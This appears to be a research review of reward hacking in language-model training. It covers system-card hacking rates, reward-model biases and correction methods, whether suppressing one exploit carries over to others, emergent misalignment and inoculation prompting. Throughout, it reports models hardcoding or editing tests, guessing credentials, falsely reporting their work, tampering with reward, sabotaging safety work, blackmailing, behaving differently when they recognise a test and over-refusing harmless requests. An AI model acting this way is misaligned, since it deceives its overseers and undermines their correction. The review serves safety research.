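The early concern was hardcoding. The Claude 4 system card, which Taucher (2025) quotes in a forum discussion, describes the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 as prone to hardcoding and to writing programs too narrow to work beyond the tests.

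Later cards include coding problems with no honest solution, so any pass is a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both hacked in 45% of attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, hacked in 37.5%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its card. Opus 4.7 was back at 45%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the rate fell from 24% for Opus 4.6 to 13.3% for Mythos Preview. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with 40 attempts per model. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts.

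As these rates changed, Anthropic also reported unfamiliar exploits. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary of the same card, lists two as novel. One exploited how a task timed the training of a language model, and the other used leaked test data. The model also ran the same code about 160 times to try to get an unusually good measurement.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a review of summaries from about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest problem was that the model stated answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported. In one visual puzzle, it privately guessed an answer, then described an analysis it had never done. The model also still edited or deleted tests. Anthropic gives no rate for either behaviour in this review, so the findings can't show whether one replaced the other.

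Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, has the most detailed comparison. Automated classifiers examined training episodes from this model and every model released since Opus 4.6.

| Behaviour in training episodes | Earlier models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward, in agentic coding tasks | 0.12% to 0.44% | 0.06% |
| Attempts to cheat, in tasks shared with recent models | Up to about 28% | About 20% |
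| False reports about its own work, in shared tasks | 0.16% to 0.59% | 0.18% |
| Misuse of credentials, in the oldest tasks | Below 0.01% | None |

Here cheating means looking outside the task's materials for answers, reference solutions or hidden tests. Attempts were hundreds of times as common as rewarded cheating, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The rate of rewarded cheating therefore depends heavily on how often attempts succeed. If developers hid the answers better, that rate could halve even if the model looked for them just as often.

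Mythos 5.1 never misused credentials in the oldest tasks, but the classifier flagged credential misuse in 0.43% of episodes across its full training mix, including attempts that the model abandoned. The higher rate may reflect new opportunities more than a shift away from other exploits, because the full mix contains newer tasks that earlier models never faced.

Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and that training rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then built a test from environments without this flaw. Every production Claude model tried to guess credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of its attempts. On separate tests for other exploits, such as searching for answer files, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time.

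Older models guessed passwords too, so the behaviour was probably newly discovered rather than displaced from coding, even though these exploits came to light when rewarded cheating in coding was at its lowest. Anthropic had vetted the environments with weaker models that failed to find some of the exploits, and it had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. When it rechecked them, it judged that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or contained an accessible exploit. It removed those environments from future training until it could improve them, and added others that discourage hacking.

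Anthropic expects some displacement in computer-use tasks, where a model might find new ways to run code if developers block access to the terminal. To measure how often that happens, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without the block. Comparing successive models can't replace this experiment. Anthropic warns that each model trained on a different mix of environments, and that a more capable model may both solve more tasks honestly and find exploits that its predecessor could not.

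Better monitoring can also make an exploit seem new when earlier monitors had missed it. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) reviewed 13 of Anthropic's cards and found that the company upgraded its monitoring with each generation, typically using its best current model to monitor the next one in training. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic partly avoided this problem by using the same judge model to grade every model's episodes for rewarded cheating.

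Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's audits look for cases in which a model internally treats a situation as a test and this affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of such cases rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. It criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. If models hack less when they recognise a test, that may explain part of a fall in the measured hacking rate.

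Unplanned events can also change training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning in 2026 after AI agents took unauthorized actions on the internet. If the next models hack less, the cause could be the pause, the removal of faulty environments, the added training against hacking or better graders. These changes could also hide displacement, because blocking one exploit might push a model towards another that a different change happens to prevent.

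## Correcting biases in a learned reward model

A hardcoded function or an edited test file is clearly an exploit, so developers can look for it and withhold the reward. A long answer to a medical question is harder to classify, because the extra length may be useful. Reward models that score such answers often over-reward length, formatting, confidence or agreement with the user. When developers correct one of these biases, the policy may write better answers or rely more on the remaining biases.

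### How a reward model acquires a bias

For each pair of answers in which a rater preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, the standard way to train a reward model minimizes

−log σ(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))

where *r* is the model's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The formula contains no information about why the rater preferred *y*₁, so any feature that helps predict the choice can raise the score.

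*ODIN* (2024), which introduced a correction for length bias, shows how strong this bias can be. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of its test pairs. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer 86.8% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 39.3% of the time when it was shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that reward models can also favour numbered lists and tables.

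Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for other biases. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with an admission of uncertainty. The test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, used questions on which the reward model normally scored the right answer highest. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Older reward models favoured long answers. The developers of several newer ones had chosen training data to remove this bias, but those models now favoured short answers, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

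Training a policy on a reward model with a slight bias can give the policy a strong one. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose half of a policy's answers are long, the reward model overrates long answers by 0.2, and β is 0.1. Long answers become e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to short ones, so their share rises from 50% to 88%.

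Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that training amplifies the features that are easiest to manipulate. Length is especially prone to this because adding words is easy. In experiments from *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training raised the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 142 to 341 tokens. In a separate test, ordinary training doubled the model's sycophancy rate from 34% to 68%.

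### Separating length from quality

A reward model's final layer, called a head, turns the model's internal features into a score. *ODIN* gives the model two heads, one for quality, *q*(*y*), and one for length, *ℓ*(*y*). Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

- **Ranking:** −log σ(*q*(*y*₁) + *ℓ*(*y*₁) − *q*(*y*₂) − *ℓ*(*y*₂)). The two scores together must predict which answer the rater preferred.
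- **Length:** |ρ(*q*, *T*)| − ρ(*ℓ*, *T*), where *T* is the number of tokens and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This term is lowest when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score follows it perfectly.
- **Overlap:** |**w**_q · **w**_ℓ|, where **w**_q and **w**_ℓ are the weights of the two heads. This term is zero when the heads read perpendicular directions in the model's features.

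The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on *q* alone. Suppose a long answer scores 3 for quality and 2 for length, while a short one scores 3.5 and 0.5. The long answer wins on the combined score, 5 to 4, but the short one wins on quality.

The correction brought the correlation between reward and length close to zero, and accuracy on the raters' preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the corrected model still picked the raters' preferred answer far more often when that answer was the longer one (82.4%) than when it was the shorter one (45.4%). These figures imply that the model favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% before the correction and 66% for the human raters. The correlation can be near zero despite this preference because the correlation covers answers to many prompts, whereas each pair compares two answers to the same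 prompt.

The distinction matters because training also compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested a later method that subtracts the estimated effect of length from each score. Across five reward models, the method cut the average size of the overall correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among 64 answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now tended to score longer answers lower.

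Fein and colleagues had more success with length by removing a direction from the reward model's internal activations. They found the direction by comparing activations for long and short answers. Removing it reduced the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. The technique failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

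GPT-4 and eight college students compared answers of similar length, and more often preferred those from policies trained with *ODIN* to those from policies trained with a length penalty. The *ODIN* policies also kept their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. But the evaluation did not measure whether lists, confident claims or agreement with the user became more common, and *ODIN* leaves other kinds of hacking to future work.

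### A length penalty and its side effects

Lamparth and colleagues did measure other features. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. They then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions and had it state how likely each answer was to be right. To measure sycophancy, they challenged the policy's answers to other questions and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer.

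| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct trivia answers | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The larger penalty shortened the answers, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate. Neither change appeared without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause them. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and argue that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence.

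The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for displacement. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, but about four-fifths of the increase came from lower accuracy. The penalty may have lowered accuracy directly, rather than by leading the policy to pursue reward for confidence. The experiment did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident answers among those the trained policy produced. The estimate of the accuracy loss is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for the trivia score under the larger penalty. Tokens and stated confidence have different units, so the results cannot be used to calculate a displacement share. The experiment also did not measure formatting, politeness or hedging in ordinary answers.

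The multiple-choice scores stayed steady throughout, so benchmarks like those used for *ODIN* could miss this kind of damage. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit: no test on a fixed set of answers can establish that a correction succeeded, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Their proof starts with one corrected reward model, which gets the same test results whichever policy developers train on it. With four different starting policies, training leads to four outcomes:

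- Quality improves and no other bias grows.
- Quality improves, but another bias grows.
- Quality falls as another bias grows.
- Quality falls without any such shift.

To distinguish these outcomes, researchers have to use the corrected reward model to train a policy or select its answers, then measure both quality and other biases. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better quality in a policy's own answers but did not track a wide enough range of other features.

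### Padding, lists and other correlated features

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for every 100 extra words and 0.5 for a bulleted list. A list that adds 50 words earns 1 point, the same as 100 words of padding. If developers remove the reward for length, padding earns nothing and the list earns 0.5. If the policy used lists mainly to add words, lists and padding may both become rarer. But if padding and lists were alternative ways to look thorough, lists may replace padding because only lists still earn a reward. GRPO makes this replacement more likely, because a bonus of 0.5 produces the same advantages as a bonus of 1 when answers differ only in whether they have a list.

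A penalty on length also rewards features that save words. If the penalty is 1 point per 100 words, the list's 50 words lose 0.5 points, which cancels its bonus, while deleting a ten-word admission of uncertainty gains 0.1 points. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that their penalty increased confidence this way, since reward models already prefer direct answers.

Responses that agree with the user may also be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although there was no significant increase in their training experiment.

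Length bias in a reward model can involve several features, and features linked to hacking can also reflect style more broadly. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) identified 22 internal features linked to hacking through length. Eight represented wordy elaboration, six restatement, five unnecessary caveats and three list-like padding. *HARVE* (2026), which edits a reward model's final layer, found that the directions linked to hacking overlapped with a broader style direction, which correlated only weakly with length (0.20). On types of answer that the edit did not target, the model's preference for the better answer rose by 2.1 points on average. This is a useful check for side effects, but it used fixed answers rather than a policy trained on the edited model.

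### Ensembles, adversarial retraining and auditing

Some methods try to correct many biases at once, such as an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. If one of three models overrates a phrase by 0.6 and the others score it correctly, the average error is only 0.2. Averaging does not help when all three models make the same error, such as overrating long answers by the same amount, and shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same preference data. *ODIN* cites a 2023 study in which Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

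Adversarial retraining finds answers that a reward model overrates, labels them as bad examples and retrains the reward model on them. One version finds these answers by looking for disagreement between reward models, so it also tends to miss errors that those models share. Developers can instead keep collecting human ratings of the current policy's answers, but *ODIN* points out that this is expensive and depends on the raters not having the same biases.

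Beigi and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, Adversarial Reward Auditing. They first train a policy called the Hacker to score highly on a fixed reward model while evading a detector called the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers. It also keeps training on older exploits that it failed to catch, so it does not forget them when the Hacker finds new ones.

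They then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy, multiplying each reward by *A*^γ, where *A* is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. In one test, *A* averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, answers with those ratings would keep 79% and 4% of their reward, respectively.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with separate training for each problem.

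| Training | Sycophancy rate | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| *ODIN* | 48.4% | 192 | 38.2% |
| Retraining on disagreements | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retraining on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

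The Auditor reduced all three problems the most, and the policies trained with it also coded more accurately than those trained on the ordinary reward model. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, while the Auditor keeps checking throughout training. But their comparison does not include repeated retraining on the Hacker's latest answers.

The Auditor also reduced biases it had not trained on. When trained only on sycophancy, it cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens, but code gaming fell less, from 61% to 48%. When trained only on length, it cut sycophancy from 72% to 42%. One detector can therefore suppress several exploits, but the experiments did not track whether a policy that loses its reward for sycophancy turns to lists or a confident tone. The Auditor also learns what a genuine answer looks like from answers that raters preferred,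 so it may accept a bias that the raters share.

### Finding the features behind a policy's habits

*IR³* works on a policy that has finished training. It trains a new reward model to pick out the trained policy's answer from a group in which the other answers come from the original policy, which reveals what training seems to have rewarded. It then breaks this reward down into internal features and uses a few hundred known hacks to find the features that are unusually active in hacked answers. Developers then retrain the policy with a reward that omits or penalizes these features.

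In one test, penalizing the features reduced the share of answers that were both longer and worse than the alternatives from 42% to 16%. In another, it cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly. Each test measured the bias that the correction targeted, so neither shows whether other biases grew. The method also needs examples of a hack in advance, so it is less useful if the model switches to an unexpected one.

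The *IR³* experiments do include one measurement of an untargeted behaviour. An ordinary length penalty, used for comparison, reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 16.8%. This result is relevant to a study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, in which a policy trained with a length penalty still hacked its reward through overcautious refusals. That study did not compare the policy with an unpenalized one, so refusals may have been just as common without the penalty.

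### Changing which criteria count

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with rubric-based rewards, ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each prompt's criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were comparable. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the policy on separate benchmarks to provide a gold score.

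Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an eight-billion-parameter model on science questions peaked near step 200, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. The model's late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. With 50% dropout, the score peaked slightly higher and fell 16.4 points. The average score between steps 400 and 600 was 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it. Dropout also lowered the share of criteria that the training judge wrongly credited, from 37.3% to 29.5%. On medical questions, dropout raised the score less, from 28.2% to 30.1%.

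Dropout may work by making narrow exploits less reliable. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, while another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead has a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 1 point for the second, so training reinforces the broader improvement more consistently. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

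Dropping criteria works less well when they are correlated. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure and each is dropped independently with a probability of 50%, at least one remains 75% of the time and still rewards headers and lists. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. This further raised the stronger judge's scores and reduced wrong credits for every model size on both subjects. A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse on medical questions than training without dropout.

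Rubric Dropout does not target a particular bias, but the stronger judge's grades give some indication of whether improving on some criteria made the model worse on others. For the eight-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, no type of criterion had a lower pass rate at step 600 than without dropout. On science questions, the pass rate rose from 42% to 56% for criteria about comparisons and from 52% to 65% for those about limitations. In a model half that size, the pass rates for a few types fell by up to one percentage point. Each condition had only one training run, and the grades do not measure how often the policies used lists or overstated their confidence.

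## Whether training against one exploit carries over to others

Training against one exploit can make others rarer only if the exploits share a cause that the training weakens, such as a general inclination to hack. Suppose the sudoku model hacks in 50 of every 100 attempts, hardcoding the answers in 40 and editing the test file in 10. The developers penalize hardcoding until it occurs in only 4. Several changes in the model could produce this drop.

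| Change in the model | Hardcodes answers | Edits the test file | All hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| It becomes less inclined to hack at all | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| It drops hardcoding and is otherwise the same | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| It replaces hardcoding with edits | 4 | 46 | 50 |

Edits become rarer only if the model becomes less inclined to hack in general. Developers who counted only hardcoded functions would see the same success whether or not that happened.

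There is some evidence that models that misbehave in one way are somewhat more likely to misbehave in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on tests of reward hacking, sycophancy, factual accuracy and other behaviour. The average correlation between two tests was 0.11, which is weak but above chance. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Newer models may do better on many tests because OpenAI worked on many problems at once, so these results don't show that training on one behaviour would change the others.

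Different exploits might also depend on the same knowledge of how the grader works. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the only models that visibly hacked were ones that also showed, when questioned directly, that they had learned to model their evaluator. The paper suggests that safety behaviour can partly keep this knowledge from showing up as hacking. If a model keeps the knowledge after giving up one exploit, it still has much of what it needs to find another.

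### How hacking spreads to other exploits

EleutherAI tested whether learning some exploits makes a model use others. Its testbed, djinn, has about 750 coding problems and a separate faulty verifier for each of 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

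The two models were therefore about equally able to use unfamiliar exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, so willingness seems to have spread more than skill. Qwen models were also very slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to hack. EleutherAI suspects the two results are related.

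This kind of spread makes displacement easier for a model like GPT-OSS. If developers repaired the verifiers for all 13 trained exploits, the model would already be producing many of the others. In the terms of the maths experiments, learning some exploits raises the propensity for the rest, which raises their exposure before any of them has been rewarded.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread with *School of Reward Hacks*, a set of mostly harmless tasks in which an assistant games a stated measure of success. Models fine-tuned on these examples also hacked in unfamiliar tasks, and some misbehaved in ways unrelated to any reward. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely.

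A model can learn to hack without this wider change. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned three open models on the same data and then asked them open-ended questions, with a prompt that encouraged gaming. All three learned to game the stated measure on new tasks. But only Qwen became clearly more misaligned, giving misaligned answers 30% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Gemma's rate barely changed, and OLMo gave no misaligned answers.

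The best-known evidence of emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning comes from a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. As Jagadeesh and colleagues describe it, the models first learned about reward hacks from documents, then trained in coding environments that they could hack. They reliably learned to exploit the reward, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

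Later results are less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and found low misalignment on every test except one about framing a colleague. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a dataset of realistic reward hacks that produced no emergent misalignment on the standard tests but did make the models misaligned in a narrower way.

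Spread to other exploits matters more for displacement than spread to sabotage, because training rewards a second exploit and can strengthen it further, but usually doesn't reward sabotaging safety work.

### Why suppression may not spread the same way

Training a model against one exploit may not discourage others, even if learning one exploit encourages others. The examples of the penalized exploit can share a specific feature, such as a list of stored answers, and the model can learn to avoid only that feature. Examples of 13 kinds of exploit, by contrast, have little in common except that they are all hacks.

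*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* cites research showing that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn, and more stable, than misalignment confined to one subject. This helps explain why bad behaviour spreads, but it doesn't mean that a general refusal to hack is easier to learn than avoiding a single exploit, especially for a model that already hacks in several ways.

If other exploits still earn reward, training can also both reduce and increase the model's general tendency to hack. In the sudoku example, each penalized hardcoded function may make the model less inclined to hack, but each rewarded edit to the test file makes it more inclined. Fine-tuning experiments leave out this conflict because they don't reward the untrained exploits.

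Beigi and colleagues tested, for the same behaviours, whether exploits spread and whether suppression carries over. They trained their Hacker policy to exploit one weakness and counted how often it exploited other weaknesses. They also trained a detector, the Auditor, on one weakness and used it to reduce the reward for suspected exploits while a policy trained on another. The table shows the results for sycophancy.

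| Weakness used in training | Sycophancy in the Hacker (36.2% before training) | Sycophancy with the Auditor (72.4% without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Code gaming | 58.7% | 54.8% |
| Length | 41.8% | 42.1% |

Learning to game code raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, four times as much as learning to exploit length did. But the Auditor trained on length exploitation cut sycophancy by more than the one trained on code gaming, 30 points compared with 18. How strongly one exploit encouraged another was therefore a poor guide to how well a defence against the first would work on the second.

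How well the Auditor detects an exploit it wasn't trained on depends on how similarly the reward model represents the two exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length scored 0.75 to 0.77 at detecting the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test exploit was code gaming. The Auditor stayed active throughout the policy's training, so these experiments show that a detector can carry over to another exploit, but not that the policy lost a general inclination to hack.

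A model can also stop using an exploit without losing its internal representation of it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised peeking, a form of cheating, from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on the model's internal activations kept peeking to 0.4% or less, but a newly fitted probe could still distinguish it from honest work almost perfectly. This result might only mean that the model recognises peeking when it occurs, but it shows that a low rate of use is not evidence that training has erased the exploit.

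### Training away milder misbehaviour

In an early test of suppressing reward hacking, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on a sequence of tasks that, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, ran from simple gaming to manipulation of the reward itself. Some models that had learned the easier forms then tampered with their reward in a task where they had not been trained to do so. Retraining models not to game the easier tasks made tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

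This is evidence that training against one exploit partly carries over to others, because the retraining targeted one set of exploits and the researchers measured a different set. But the models are now old, and the experiment did not test what happens if training continues while tampering is still rewarded.

More recent work suggests that the content of the training matters at least as much as the behaviour it targets. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in their test produced only a narrow improvement, and the same happened in a released model. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, its blackmail rate in the test fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the dilemmas.

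Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user about an ethical dilemma carried over much better. Claude drafted each answer, then reviewed the conversation and rewrote the answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on the rewritten answers reduced the misbehaviour rate from the original model's 22% to about 1%, while training on answers without the rewriting only reduced it to 19%. Both sets of conversations asked for advice about the same kinds of problem, so the improvement depended on the quality of the answers, not the format.

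Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, they trained models on such documents and then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach harmlessness. The improvement lasted, and the models kept improving.

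However, those tasks rewarded good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Their results therefore support the idea that a model can learn a broad disposition, but do not show whether that disposition would survive training that rewards the model for acting against it.

### Permitting the exploit during training

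With inoculation prompting, developers permit or request the exploit in the training prompts, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Researchers measure the effect by testing this model and one trained the same way without the instruction, using ordinary prompts for both.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. They trained Qwen 2 7B only on programs that hardcoded the answer to a visible test, and added an instruction to each prompt asking for code that would work only on that test. On ordinary prompts, the model hardcoded less often than one trained on the same programs without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning.

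A likely explanation is that the instruction already makes the exploit probable, so training has less to change. Fine-tuning minimizes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the example answer. If the model would hardcode with a probability of 0.01 on an ordinary prompt, the loss is 4.6 and training has to change the model considerably. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1 and there is little left to learn. Whatever the model does learn may also depend on the instruction being present.

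Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. Instructions on unrelated subjects worked much worse. But inoculation still worked on the Qwen model even though none of the instructions made it hardcode before training, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

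In reinforcement learning, the exploit still earns reward while the instruction is present, so the method does not block the exploit or create a new incentive to find another during training. Its success depends on whether the exploit remains conditional on the instruction, as it did in *Countdown-Code* but not in every run of the LeetCode experiments.

The effect on the exploit and the effect on wider misbehaviour can differ. The table shows Africa and Holmes's results for the *School of Reward Hacks* data. The gaming score, out of 100, measures how much the models gamed new tasks when nothing in the prompt asked them to. The misalignment rate comes from open-ended questions asked with the inoculation instruction, or a similar one, back in the prompt.

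| Model | Gaming score, ordinary fine-tuning | Gaming score, inoculation | Misalignment, ordinary fine-tuning | Misalignment, inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 78 | 17 | 30% | 15% |
| Gemma | 81 | 18 | 13% | 8% |
| OLMo | 44 | 31 | 0% | 4% |

Inoculation reduced gaming in all three models, but OLMo became slightly more misaligned when the instruction was restored. This version of the method also included examples of good answers, which may account for part of the reduction.

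Inoculation can strengthen an exploit while hiding it from ordinary prompts. In another of Africa and Holmes's tests, ordinary fine-tuning led Qwen to hardcode answers to 96% of new programming problems, and inoculation cut this to 5%. But when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back, the inoculated model hardcoded answers 76% of the time, compared with 32% for the original model given the same instruction.

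Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type, then removing the token after training. When given the English instruction, Qwen then hardcoded only 30% of the time, about as often as the original model. Gemma still did so 74% of the time, compared with 97% for the original Gemma. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

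The most encouraging result on wider misbehaviour comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues. They found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has since used the method in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6. But Golechha and colleagues, who studied open models, found that an instruction to "please hack" produced the highest average misalignment. They acknowledge that low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this.

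Ordinary tests can also overstate the benefit. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved well with no system prompt but gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts, including one that told it to be direct and honest. A separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that even the statement "You write secure code" could trigger the misbehaviour.

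Reinforcement learning may reduce this problem, because the model learns from its own answers rather than someone else's. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. When they restored the exact prompt, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the original no longer had any effect. In a similar experiment, however, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers helped little.

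The same problem affects other ways of suppressing bad behaviour. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it gave almost no misaligned answers on standard tests, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, it still gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when the prompt asked for a format that resembled the code. A study of whether training against one exploit carries over to others should therefore test the untargeted exploits with prompts that resemble the training tasks. Otherwise it may miss exploits that the model still uses in those contexts.

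Inoculation can also be very specific, suppressing one behaviour but not another learned from the same data. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which an assistant praised the user and confirmed the user's correct answer to a maths problem. The model also learned to confirm wrong answers. Instructions to assume that the user was right usually reduced this. Most instructions to praise the user reduced only the praise, and agreement with wrong answers stayed as common as before or became more common.

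### Rewarding good behaviour in another field

Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour instead of penalizing an exploit. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. They tested both models in areas other than health.

The model with the health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests. On coding tasks with no honest solution, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. If that score is the share of attempts without a hack, the hacking rate fell from about 86% to 60%. That would be a large drop for training that included no extra coding tasks, though the model would still be hacking in most attempts.

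In a related experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on conversations from many fields, and it improved significantly on 7 of 10 representative tests. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead, the resulting model improved significantly on none. The gain therefore came from what the training rewarded rather than from the subjects of the conversations.

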